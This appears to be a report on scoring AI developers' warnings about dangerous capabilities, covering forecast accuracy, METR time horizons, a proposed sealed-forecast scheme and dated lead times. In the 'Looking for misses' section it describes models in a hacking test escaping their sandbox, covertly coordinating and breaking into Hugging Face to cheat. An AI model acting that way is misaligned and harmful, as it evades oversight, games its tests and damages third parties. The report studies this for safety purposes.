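| Never on | 0 | 0% | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Selective | 12 | 20% | 1 of 4 | 3.2 |
| Jumpy | 45 | 75% | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Always on | 60 | 100% | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The selective alarm and the less selective one caught the same three events. An alarm switched on at random for 20 percent of the time, as long as the selective one was on, would have only a 3 percent chance of doing as well. A random alarm that was on for as long as the less selective one would have a 74 percent chance.

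Counting false alarms, as researchers do for outbreak programs, would not expose the alarm that is always on, because an alarm that goes off once and never stops can add at most one to the count. The diagram exposes it by placing it on the guesswork line. A developer that flagged every new model would fall on the same line.

### What 1,514 intelligence forecasts showed

Seismologists have to wait years for each result, whereas intelligence analysts make forecasts every week, though their agencies rarely check how accurate the forecasts were. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) obtained the internal reports of 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given most of their predictions a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, but left these numbers out of the finished reports.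 One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

Two experts from outside the division established what had happened in each case. Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

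The analysts' main bias was underconfidence, which was strongest on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. When they gave an event a 75 percent chance, 90 percent would have been more accurate. A simple adjustment of this kind removed almost two-thirds of the average gap between their probabilities and how often the events happened. Mandel and Barnes later scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and again found good accuracy and too little confidence (*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, 2017).

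About a fifth of the numerical forecasts in the first study were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes left these out, and found that counting them as partly right or unknown would have raised the average only to 0.090. They suggest that the analysts may have done well because they had to defend each judgement to sceptical managers.

These results are much more encouraging than the history of surprise attacks, but the two are compatible. If one more forecast had given a 10 percent chance of a war that then broke out, it would have scored 0.81 but raised the set's average by only about 0.0005. As with Japan's earthquake scores before 2011, a good average is little evidence of accuracy in the rare case that matters most, so the scorers would have to report results for such questions separately.

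### Experts who were too late, then too early

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records when AI would reach certain abilities. One question was when an AI model would do as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

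Most of the surveyed experts expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached that level by April 2025, only months after the survey. The respondents had considered the milestone important. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match the top team. Anyone who had relied on their dates to decide when to build safeguards would have been at least five years late.

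The same institute then recorded forecasts for a trial in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of each group would finish the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

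| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including the group above | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters were too pessimistic. The trial found no significant benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit because so few novices succeeded (about five in one group and about four in the other). The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups of forecasters were small.

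Forecasters thus expected the test score too late and the practical help too early. A developer whose danger threshold concerns practical help would need to forecast both. Otherwise, if novices still failed in the laboratory, success on the virology test would look like a false alarm, or people might ignore how fast the scores were rising. Parry and colleagues also asked about repeats of the trial. After seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. A new trial could show whether forecasters had overcorrected.

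### Extending METR's trend

The best-known trend for forecasting AI comes from METR, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve to the model's results to estimate the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50 percent time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can work unattended for that long.

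Extending the trend requires a doubling time, and estimates for recent years have kept falling. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

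This choice greatly affects warning time. An increase from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 590 days on the long trend and 390 on the recent one. A developer that planned its safeguards around the long trend could be more than six months late even if progress was steady.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the horizon of the best model at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the long trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The increase from five to 12 hours had taken two and a half months, compared with about eight months at the pace of the long trend.

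By March, Cotra (2026) thought her January forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours, but she pointed out that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once.

People have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours.

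In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so for several months nobody could have properly judged Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. METR has since added far longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work requiring judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, also think these capabilities are harder to measure than before. A forecast recorded in advance therefore needs a test that will still be difficult at the deadline.

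The doubling time seems fairly solid. It changed by less than 10 percent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The error would do no harm if the forecast and the final measurement both contained it, but it would matter to a developer trying to predict when models could do a real job of a given length.

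Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

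A trend can also change when AI starts to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold that was 12 months away at the old rate would be about six months away at the new one, with a range of four to nine.

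### Forecasting from smaller and earlier models

Developers can forecast from evidence that outsiders lack. While training GPT-4, OpenAI registered a prediction of how well the finished model would write short programs, based on models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The prediction came close, but it excluded the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. The company said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training future large models.

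Outside researchers have had some success forecasting published scores. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues used data on earlier models to forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the start of 2026. The best published result by then was about 81 percent, so the forecast was respectable. But both examples concern programming, where a computer can check the answers and scores had been rising steadily for years. They are little evidence of whether anyone can forecast how much AI would help with a biological attack.

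### What Europe asks developers to forecast

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already asks signatories that develop the most advanced models for forecasts of danger. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, such a signatory defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

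The estimate may be a range of dates or a full set of probabilities, and the developer must justify it and explain its assumptions. The developer must also make its best efforts to collect information for the estimate after releasing a model. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted safety framework within five business days of the developer confirming it, but the public may get only a summary.

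This is closer to a testable warning claim than anything in the developers' own policies, but an estimate of "between 2027 and 2031" would apparently satisfy it. The code doesn't require anyone to compare the estimate with what happened. It does require developers to consider uncertainties in their risk assessments when they set safety margins, and it gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. A developer could hardly judge that accuracy without keeping its old forecasts. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies to adapt, with a section for the estimated timelines, so the AI Office could ask for probabilities there without creating a new document.

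### A sealed-forecast scheme

In a stricter version, each developer would submit a quarterly forecast of when its own models will cross each danger threshold. An independent body would keep the forecasts sealed until it was safe to publish them.

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the developer lodges | For each threshold, a fixed set of tasks and a pass mark; the elicitation effort; the chance of crossing by the end of each of the next four quarters; the time needed to put safeguards in place |
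| Who holds it | A public body such as the EU's AI Office, which can read it immediately |
| What the public sees at first | The date, the number of forecasts lodged and a digital fingerprint of each |
| Who decides the outcome | An outside laboratory, which tests the developer's best model every quarter, including unreleased ones |
| When the public sees the rest | 30 days after the last quarter ends, or up to six months later if early publication would help an attacker |

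The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from the document. Changing a single digit of the forecast would produce a different string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The developer should add random characters to the document first, because an outsider could otherwise calculate the fingerprints of likely forecasts and look for a match.

Whoever holds the sealed forecasts must open all of them, because a company that could choose which to reveal might submit one predicting that the threshold will be crossed early and another predicting that it will be crossed late, then show the public only the one that came true.

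Suppose a developer files the following forecast on 1 January. Its model crosses the threshold on 20 August, and the laboratory confirms this at the end of September. The rival forecast is an extrapolation of the developer's public scores.

| Crossed by the end of | Developer's forecast | Trend forecast | Outcome | Developer's score | Trend's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 10% | No | 0.003 | 0.010 |
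| June | 20% | 25% | No | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| September | 50% | 40% | Yes | 0.250 | 0.360 |
| December | 75% | 55% | Yes | 0.063 | 0.203 |
| Average | | | | 0.089 | 0.159 |

The developer's forecast was better than the trend's, so its private information helped. To turn the forecast into a warning, the developer would also commit to an action. It might promise to start work on safeguards whenever the chance of crossing within the next two quarters reaches 20 percent. In the example, that happens on 1 January. If the safeguards take 165 days, they are ready on 15 June, leaving a usable lead time of 66 days. If the probabilities are accurate, acting at 20 percent means accepting up to four false alarms for each real crossing. The holder could plot the alarms on a Molchan diagram.

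Forecasting danger thresholds alone would take too long to build a useful track record, so the developer should also forecast lower, harmless milestones on the same tests. If it gave 20 events a 10 percent chance each and five or more happened, that would be good evidence of overconfidence, since bad luck would produce this result only about 4 percent of the time. But one new training method could carry a model past several milestones at once, and the scorers should count that as little more than one surprise.

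A developer can also influence the result. It could make a forecast of "no crossing" come true by testing its model half-heartedly, so the laboratory does the testing, with a level of effort fixed beforehand. A developer could also stop training because its forecast was alarming. Counting that as a failed forecast would punish the developer for being cautious, so the judge should void the remaining quarters. The judge should also publish how often this happens, because otherwise a company could escape every bad score by announcing a pause.

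### Would publication give away secrets?

Developers could reasonably object that a forecast reveals when their next model will be ready and how good they expect it to be. A competitor might use this information to plan a release, or a thief to decide when to steal the weights.

Developers have real commercial reasons to limit what they disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing evidence. A sealed forecast requires less disclosure than that, because it contains no training methods and the model it describes will often be on sale by the time the public reads it.

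The Canadian forecasts are a useful precedent. The analysts' probabilities stayed in internal reports and outside experts scored them later, so the public learned how accurate the analysts were without learning which countries they had written about. In the most sensitive cases, an AI developer could likewise let the holder publish only its average scores and usable lead times, although the public would then have to trust that the holder had calculated them correctly.

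Companies also reveal such expectations when they have to. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Nobody can score that statement because it gives no date or probability. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold.

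Security concerns are a better reason to delay publishing a forecast than to never publish it. If a developer forecasts that a model will be dangerous in June and its safeguards won't be ready until August, publishing the forecast in May could help someone trying to steal the model. But this is also the forecast that somebody outside the company most needs to see in time. Whoever holds the sealed forecasts therefore needs staff who read each one when it arrives, and the authority to question a developer whose safeguards will take longer than its own forecast allows.

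## AI developers' warnings so far

Nobody has yet run a sealed-forecast scheme, so the closest thing to a record of AI forecasts is developers' own safety documents. Since February 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each announced that a model was near a danger threshold. In several of those cases, the developer later decided that a model had reached the threshold or might have. The time between the warning and that decision gives a lead time, although the developer chose both dates.

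### Three warnings that a crossing followed

OpenAI's best-known warning was about biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level of biological capability. Its o3 model was still below that level. On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web by itself, and treated it as High.

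Before the June warning, OpenAI had published another on 25 February 2025, in the system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for a research tool called deep research. It wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. Counting from that day, the lead time was 142 days.

The cyber warnings followed the same pattern. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model released on 19 November 2025, OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold for hacking "in the near future". It repeated the sentence for the next model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI issued its more prominent warning on 10 December, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* pointed out that OpenAI gave no date for the first High model.

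That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. The lead time was 78 days from the November warning and 57 from the December one.

A simple extrapolation might have worked as well as OpenAI's warning. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted a nearly perfect score by early January. The comparison is rough because the exercise is much narrower than the High threshold, but OpenAI's warning probably didn't require much foresight by then.

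Anthropic gave the third warning. Its policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, required stronger protection against theft and against misuse for weapons such as biological ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it wrote of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. That model, Claude Opus 4, was released on 22 May, 87 days after the warning. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company could not rule out ASL-3 abilities in biology and related fields, and that it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards.

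Anthropic's warning was the easiest of the three to check, because it was specifically about the next model. If Claude Opus 4 had been clearly below the threshold, anyone could have counted the warning as mistaken. OpenAI's "near future" turned out to be 11 weeks for hacking, and the wait after the similar warning for biology was 20 weeks, but both warnings would have looked just as correct after 40 weeks.

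### Google's alerts

Google uses a formal alert threshold, so its flags are easier to identify. The models in the table are the ones that bear on biology and hacking. (Google's biology threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

| Model | Date | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By June 2025 | Below alert threshold | Above alert threshold, below danger threshold |
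| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Above alert threshold, danger threshold undecided | Above alert threshold, below danger threshold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below revised alert threshold | Above alert threshold, below danger threshold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below alert threshold | Above alert threshold, below danger threshold |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | May and July 2026 | No new full assessment | Below danger threshold after extra tests |
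| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Above alert threshold, below danger threshold | Above alert threshold, below danger threshold |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No new full assessment | No new full assessment |

The labels in the hacking column barely change, even though the models improved a great deal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a set that tests key hacking skills. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12. Google had also built a harder set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Both models got the same label, so an outsider could not have told from the labels alone how much of the safety buffer was left.

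An alert threshold can also give its warning only once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the safety buffer is meant to let Google assume, when a model is below the alert threshold, that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the danger threshold. Google has not been able to assume this for hacking since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and has relied on extra tests of whether each model has reached the danger threshold. The hacking alarm has in effect been on since mid-2025, and on a Molchan diagram an alarm that is always on does no better than guesswork. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High for hacking. This was sensible preparation, but as a forecast it has the same weakness as an alarm that is always on.

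The biology results show how quickly a buffer can disappear. In a comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as below the alert threshold for biology. The next major model, Deep Think, was above it, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the danger threshold. Google had tested Deep Think fully because it differed so much from earlier models. By November, Google had concluded from further analysis that the model was below the danger threshold. The assumption behind the buffer therefore held, but nobody outside Google could measure by how much.

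Google's second biology alert may have come late. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) relied on the February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google judged that the newer models had no important new abilities in the areas its framework covers. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that some experts had obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of two harmful scenarios. Google judged that the model was still below the danger threshold because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it. If Google was wrong about one of the two earlier models, the alert was up to three months late. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on the August results in the same way.

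Gemini 4 Argon is the next test of these alerts. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was giving the model first to a selected group of cyber defenders, and that the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The restricted release suggests that Google took the model's hacking ability seriously, but it does not show which threshold the model had reached. If Argon was at the danger threshold for hacking, or Google could not rule that out, the first alert came about 16 months before the model. Otherwise, the capability that the alert warned about has not yet arrived.

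### The dated record

For each case, the table shows the time from the earliest public warning to the day the developer first treated a model as over the danger threshold or could not rule out that it was.

| Case | First flag | Reached or not ruled out | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (ASL-3) | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days | Anthropic and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card |
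| OpenAI, biology (High) | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 142 days, or 29 from the June warning | OpenAI, Axios and the deep research system card |
| Google, hacking | By June 2025 | No model up to September 2026 | None yet | Google DeepMind |
| Google, biology, first alert | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025, ruled out by November | 0 days, later withdrawn | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI, hacking (High) | 19 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 78 days, or 57 from the December warning | OpenAI, Fortune |
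| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | 6 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 0 days, or 26 to the firm rating | OpenAI's announcements about Astra |
| Google, biology, second alert | August 2026 | No model up to September 2026 | None yet | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic, automated research | Stock-market filing, 2026 | Disputed | None yet | Anthropic's filing |

Cotra disputes the last case because she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that Anthropic said in its filing it might soon meet. That autumn, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

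Under a simple scoring rule, a flag is a false alarm if no model reaches the danger threshold within a year. Five of the flags are old enough to score. Google's first two were false alarms and the other three were not, so the false-alarm rate is 40 percent.

That comparison is unfair to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic treated their models as having crossed the threshold because they could not rule it out, so their flags counted as successes. Google had similar doubts about Deep Think but investigated further and ruled the danger out, so its flag counted as a false alarm. Under this rule, a developer could get a perfect score by warning about every model and never looking closely enough to rule anything out.

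### Crossings that nobody confirmed

In all three successful cases, it is uncertain when the dangerous capability arrived. OpenAI said it was taking a precautionary approach with GPT-5.3-Codex and had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. It said much the same about ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out ASL-3 abilities in Claude Opus 4. A strict scorer who counted only demonstrated crossings would count none of the three as successes, only as warnings with no confirmed arrival yet.

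An outside test supports some of that doubt. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on individual hacking tasks but completed none of the full attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative stance that lower "canary" thresholds may trigger. If a lower threshold did trigger it, the 5 February rating was closer to a second warning than to the arrival of the dangerous capability, and the true lead time was longer than 78 days.

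The 29 days could also overstate the warning time. Developers train and test models before announcing them, so OpenAI may already have had a version of ChatGPT agent when it published its June warning. If so, the warning gave the public 29 days' notice but gave the company little or none. Only the dates of internal test results could settle this.

Even the outside evidence on biology conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by April 2025, two months before OpenAI's June warning. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant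 benefit from mid-2025 models. Models therefore became dangerous in April 2025, in July, or later, depending on which result counts as meaningful help.

Astra had the shortest warning of the cases on record. It is also the closest to a confirmed threshold crossing, because OpenAI later designated it as having reached the Critical level.

### An alert threshold that moved

Google's first biology alert has had a different score at each stage.

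| Judged in | What Google had reported by then | Score for the alert of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Deep Think above the alert threshold and possibly at the danger threshold | Lead time of zero |
| November 2025 | Deep Think below the danger threshold, Gemini 3 Pro below a revised alert threshold | Flag with no arrival |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash above the alert threshold but below the danger threshold | False alarm after a year, or an early warning still in force |

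Google changed what it was measuring between the first two dates. Under the August 2025 threshold, a model counted as dangerous if it could significantly help a poorly resourced person with scientific protocols, and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions in September. The new biology threshold was based on the additional harm expected from people with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios.

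Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the alert threshold that Deep Think had passed, though it doesn't seem to have been less capable in biology. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning and about the same on the virology troubleshooting test. The change in definition therefore probably explains most of the change in status.

The new definition may well be better. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and left out details that an attacker would need, findings that a test of knowledge would miss. But an outsider can't tell whether the first alert was a mistake or whether Google raised the threshold just as its models reached it. Google could show which by scoring Deep Think against the new threshold and Gemini 3 Pro against the old one, and publishing both results. The same check would be useful for the second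 biology alert, because Google changed its framework again in April 2026, adding a further set of "tracked" capability levels.

### When other people can get the capability

All these lead times end when a developer's own model crosses a threshold. For many attackers, the more important date is when they can run an equally capable model without safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

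If that gap holds for GPT-5.3-Codex, an open-weight equivalent would appear between about 5 August and 5 September 2026. The table shows OpenAI's hacking warning scored both ways. The last column counts from the November warning and uses the 165-day response time of the invented company in the first example.

| Arrival | Date | Lead time from 19 November | Lead time from 10 December | Usable lead time with a 165-day response |
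|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI treats its own model as High | 5 February 2026 | 78 days | 57 days | −87 days |
| An open-weight model catches up | 5 August to 5 September 2026 | 259 to 290 days | 238 to 269 days | 94 to 125 days |

Depending on which meaning is used, the same warning came almost three months too late or at least three months early. Neither figure is exact. Epoch AI measured the gap between closed and open-weight models in October, and it may have been different in February. An earlier closed model may also have matched GPT-5.3-Codex's level of skill, in which case open-weight models would have caught up sooner.

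The longer lead time is also of little use to OpenAI, because its monitoring and refusals have no effect on someone who has downloaded another company's model. The people who could use those eight or nine months were those who run hospitals, banks and power grids, by repairing flaws in their software before attackers had a tool to find them. How much a warning helps them depends on how detailed it is. A hospital can't work out what to repair, or by when, from a warning that "upcoming models will be better at hacking".

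The open-weight date is also too late for two kinds of attacker. Someone who steals the weights has the capability immediately, and so does a customer who gets around the safeguards. The capability became available to such customers on the day of release, 5 February.

### Looking for misses

A record built from developers' warnings will tend to omit events that developers didn't warn about. Researchers can find these misses by starting from events and checking whether a developer warned of them beforehand.

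One possible miss is the hacking ability of Anthropic's first Claude Mythos model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covered Anthropic's models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that Anthropic assessed hacking without a formal threshold in its policy. With no threshold to cross, the model's hacking ability cannot count as a miss in the strict sense.

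In autumn 2025, Anthropic staff wrote that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an inflection point. This warning was too general to score because it gave no level of ability, date or planned response. Leaving Mythos out of the count would reward Anthropic for not setting a threshold, but counting it as a miss would hold the company to a promise it never made. It is probably best to report it separately, as an important capability that the warning system did not cover.

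Other developers had larger gaps in their reporting. In the same comparison, Meta and xAI had tested for hacking ability but reported no result against a danger threshold, and three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had not mentioned such tests. The absence of flags from these five companies is therefore not evidence either way about whether their models were dangerous.

The second candidate is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment. They then moved from system to system and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

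OpenAI had warned about the skill involved months earlier, and had been treating models as High capability in hacking since February. But its warnings and related safeguards mainly addressed customers who might misuse a released model. This danger came from models in the company's own test environment, with no attacker involved. The warning might have helped a hospital prepare for AI-assisted criminals, but Hugging Face had no public notice that another company's tests could reach it.

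According to a timeline cited by CSIS, weeks before the attack, OpenAI models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. If that account is right, people had the evidence and did not treat it as a warning, which makes the failure more like the intelligence surprises of 1973 and 2023 than like a test that missed something.

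It is harder to say whether the incident counts as a miss for OpenAI's Critical level. That level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and one break-in doesn't prove that a model can do this to many systems. Still, OpenAI concluded only on 6 August, 16 days after disclosing the break-in, that it could not rule out Critical ability. If the break-in showed that the danger had already arrived, the warning for that level came at least 16 days late.

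### How much a few successes can prove

Suppose that each of a developer's warnings has the same chance, p, of coming before the danger, and that the cases are independent. The chance that n warnings in a row are all timely is p^n. A perfect record is therefore hard to explain if p^n is very small. The usual cut-off is 5 percent, which gives a lower bound of

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Timely warnings, with no misses | 95 percent lower bound on the success rate |
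|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

On a generous reading, the record contains three timely warnings, which is only enough to support a claim that the success rate is at least 37 percent. Five out of five would support a claim of at least 55 percent, because a developer with a 55 percent success rate would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Supporting a claim of at least 90 percent would take 29 timely warnings with no misses, or 45 timely warnings and one miss.

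The answer depends heavily on how one case, Astra, is counted. If the 26 days before its firm rating count as a timely warning, the record is four out of four and the bound rises to 47 percent. If OpenAI's first doubt counts as arrival, the record is three out of four and the bound falls to 25 percent. There have been four arrivals in the 22 months since the first flag, and at that pace 29 arrivals would take about 13 years.

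Even these figures are too favourable, because the cases aren't independent. Two of the three successes came from OpenAI, as did Astra. OpenAI decided under the same policy when to warn and when to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and it used nearly the same sentence about the "near future" for biology and for hacking. If its two successes count as one piece of evidence, the record contains two independent cases and supports a success rate of just 22 percent.

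Pooling results from several developers adds less evidence than it would if their tests were independent. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used virology questions from SecureBio and laboratory questions from a second shared source. A flaw in those questions could mislead all three companies, much as one faulty communications link affected three Nevada seismometers in the ShakeAlert earthquake warning system.

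Failures are more informative than successes in a record this short, because three cases can't do much to confirm a vague promise but can cast serious doubt on a specific one. No developer has promised 120 days' warning, but suppose one had promised at least that much in nine cases out of ten. Counting from the earliest flags, the three lead times are 142, 87 and 78 days, so only one meets the promise. If the promise were sound, a result this bad would happen about 3 percent of the time, though OpenAI's cases aren't independent, which weakens the result somewhat.

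## Measuring how long it takes to act

The three AI warnings that came before a danger threshold gave 78, 87 and 142 days' notice, counting from the earliest public flag. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the company can act. 78 days is plenty if it can switch on new safeguards within a week, but far too short if it has to rebuild the security of its data centres.

Usable lead time is lead time minus response time, so an outsider has to measure both, and capability tests help only with the first. Researchers measure response time by asking people what they did after a real alert, watching organisations in a drill, or going through records of past responses. Records are usually the best evidence, and they are the basis of the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. But records exist only for actions somebody has already had to take, and many responses to dangerous AI would be new.

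### What people in Japan did when the alert came

Seismologists count a warning as useful if it leaves people enough time to get under cover, which assumes that people try. *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* (Nakayachi, Becker and colleagues, 2019) checked this assumption by surveying people who had received warnings before two earthquakes in 2018. The first survey covered 299 people in and around Gunma prefecture after a warning on 17 June. The second covered 450 people after a warning on 7 July for an earthquake off the coast of Chiba.

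Most people stayed still because they were concentrating on bracing themselves mentally for the shaking, rather than to stay safe. They thought the warning had been effective because it gave them time to do this, and they expected to do the same next time.

Someone who never takes cover has an infinite response time, and doubling the warning time would not have protected them any better. Averaging response times only over the people who took cover would therefore make the warning system look more useful than it was. The surveys also suggest that asking people whether a warning helped may be a poor test, since respondents were satisfied with warnings that most of them had not used as the system's designers intended.

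Phones may contribute to the delay. In an interview published by Doshisha University, Nakayachi said that designers expect people to protect themselves as soon as an alert arrives, but people stand still and look at their screens. His research group also tested whether training would help people turn their attention to the right thing more quickly. Nakayachi says in *Psychological approach to improving the effectiveness of Earthquake Early Warnings* that the experiment did not support the idea.

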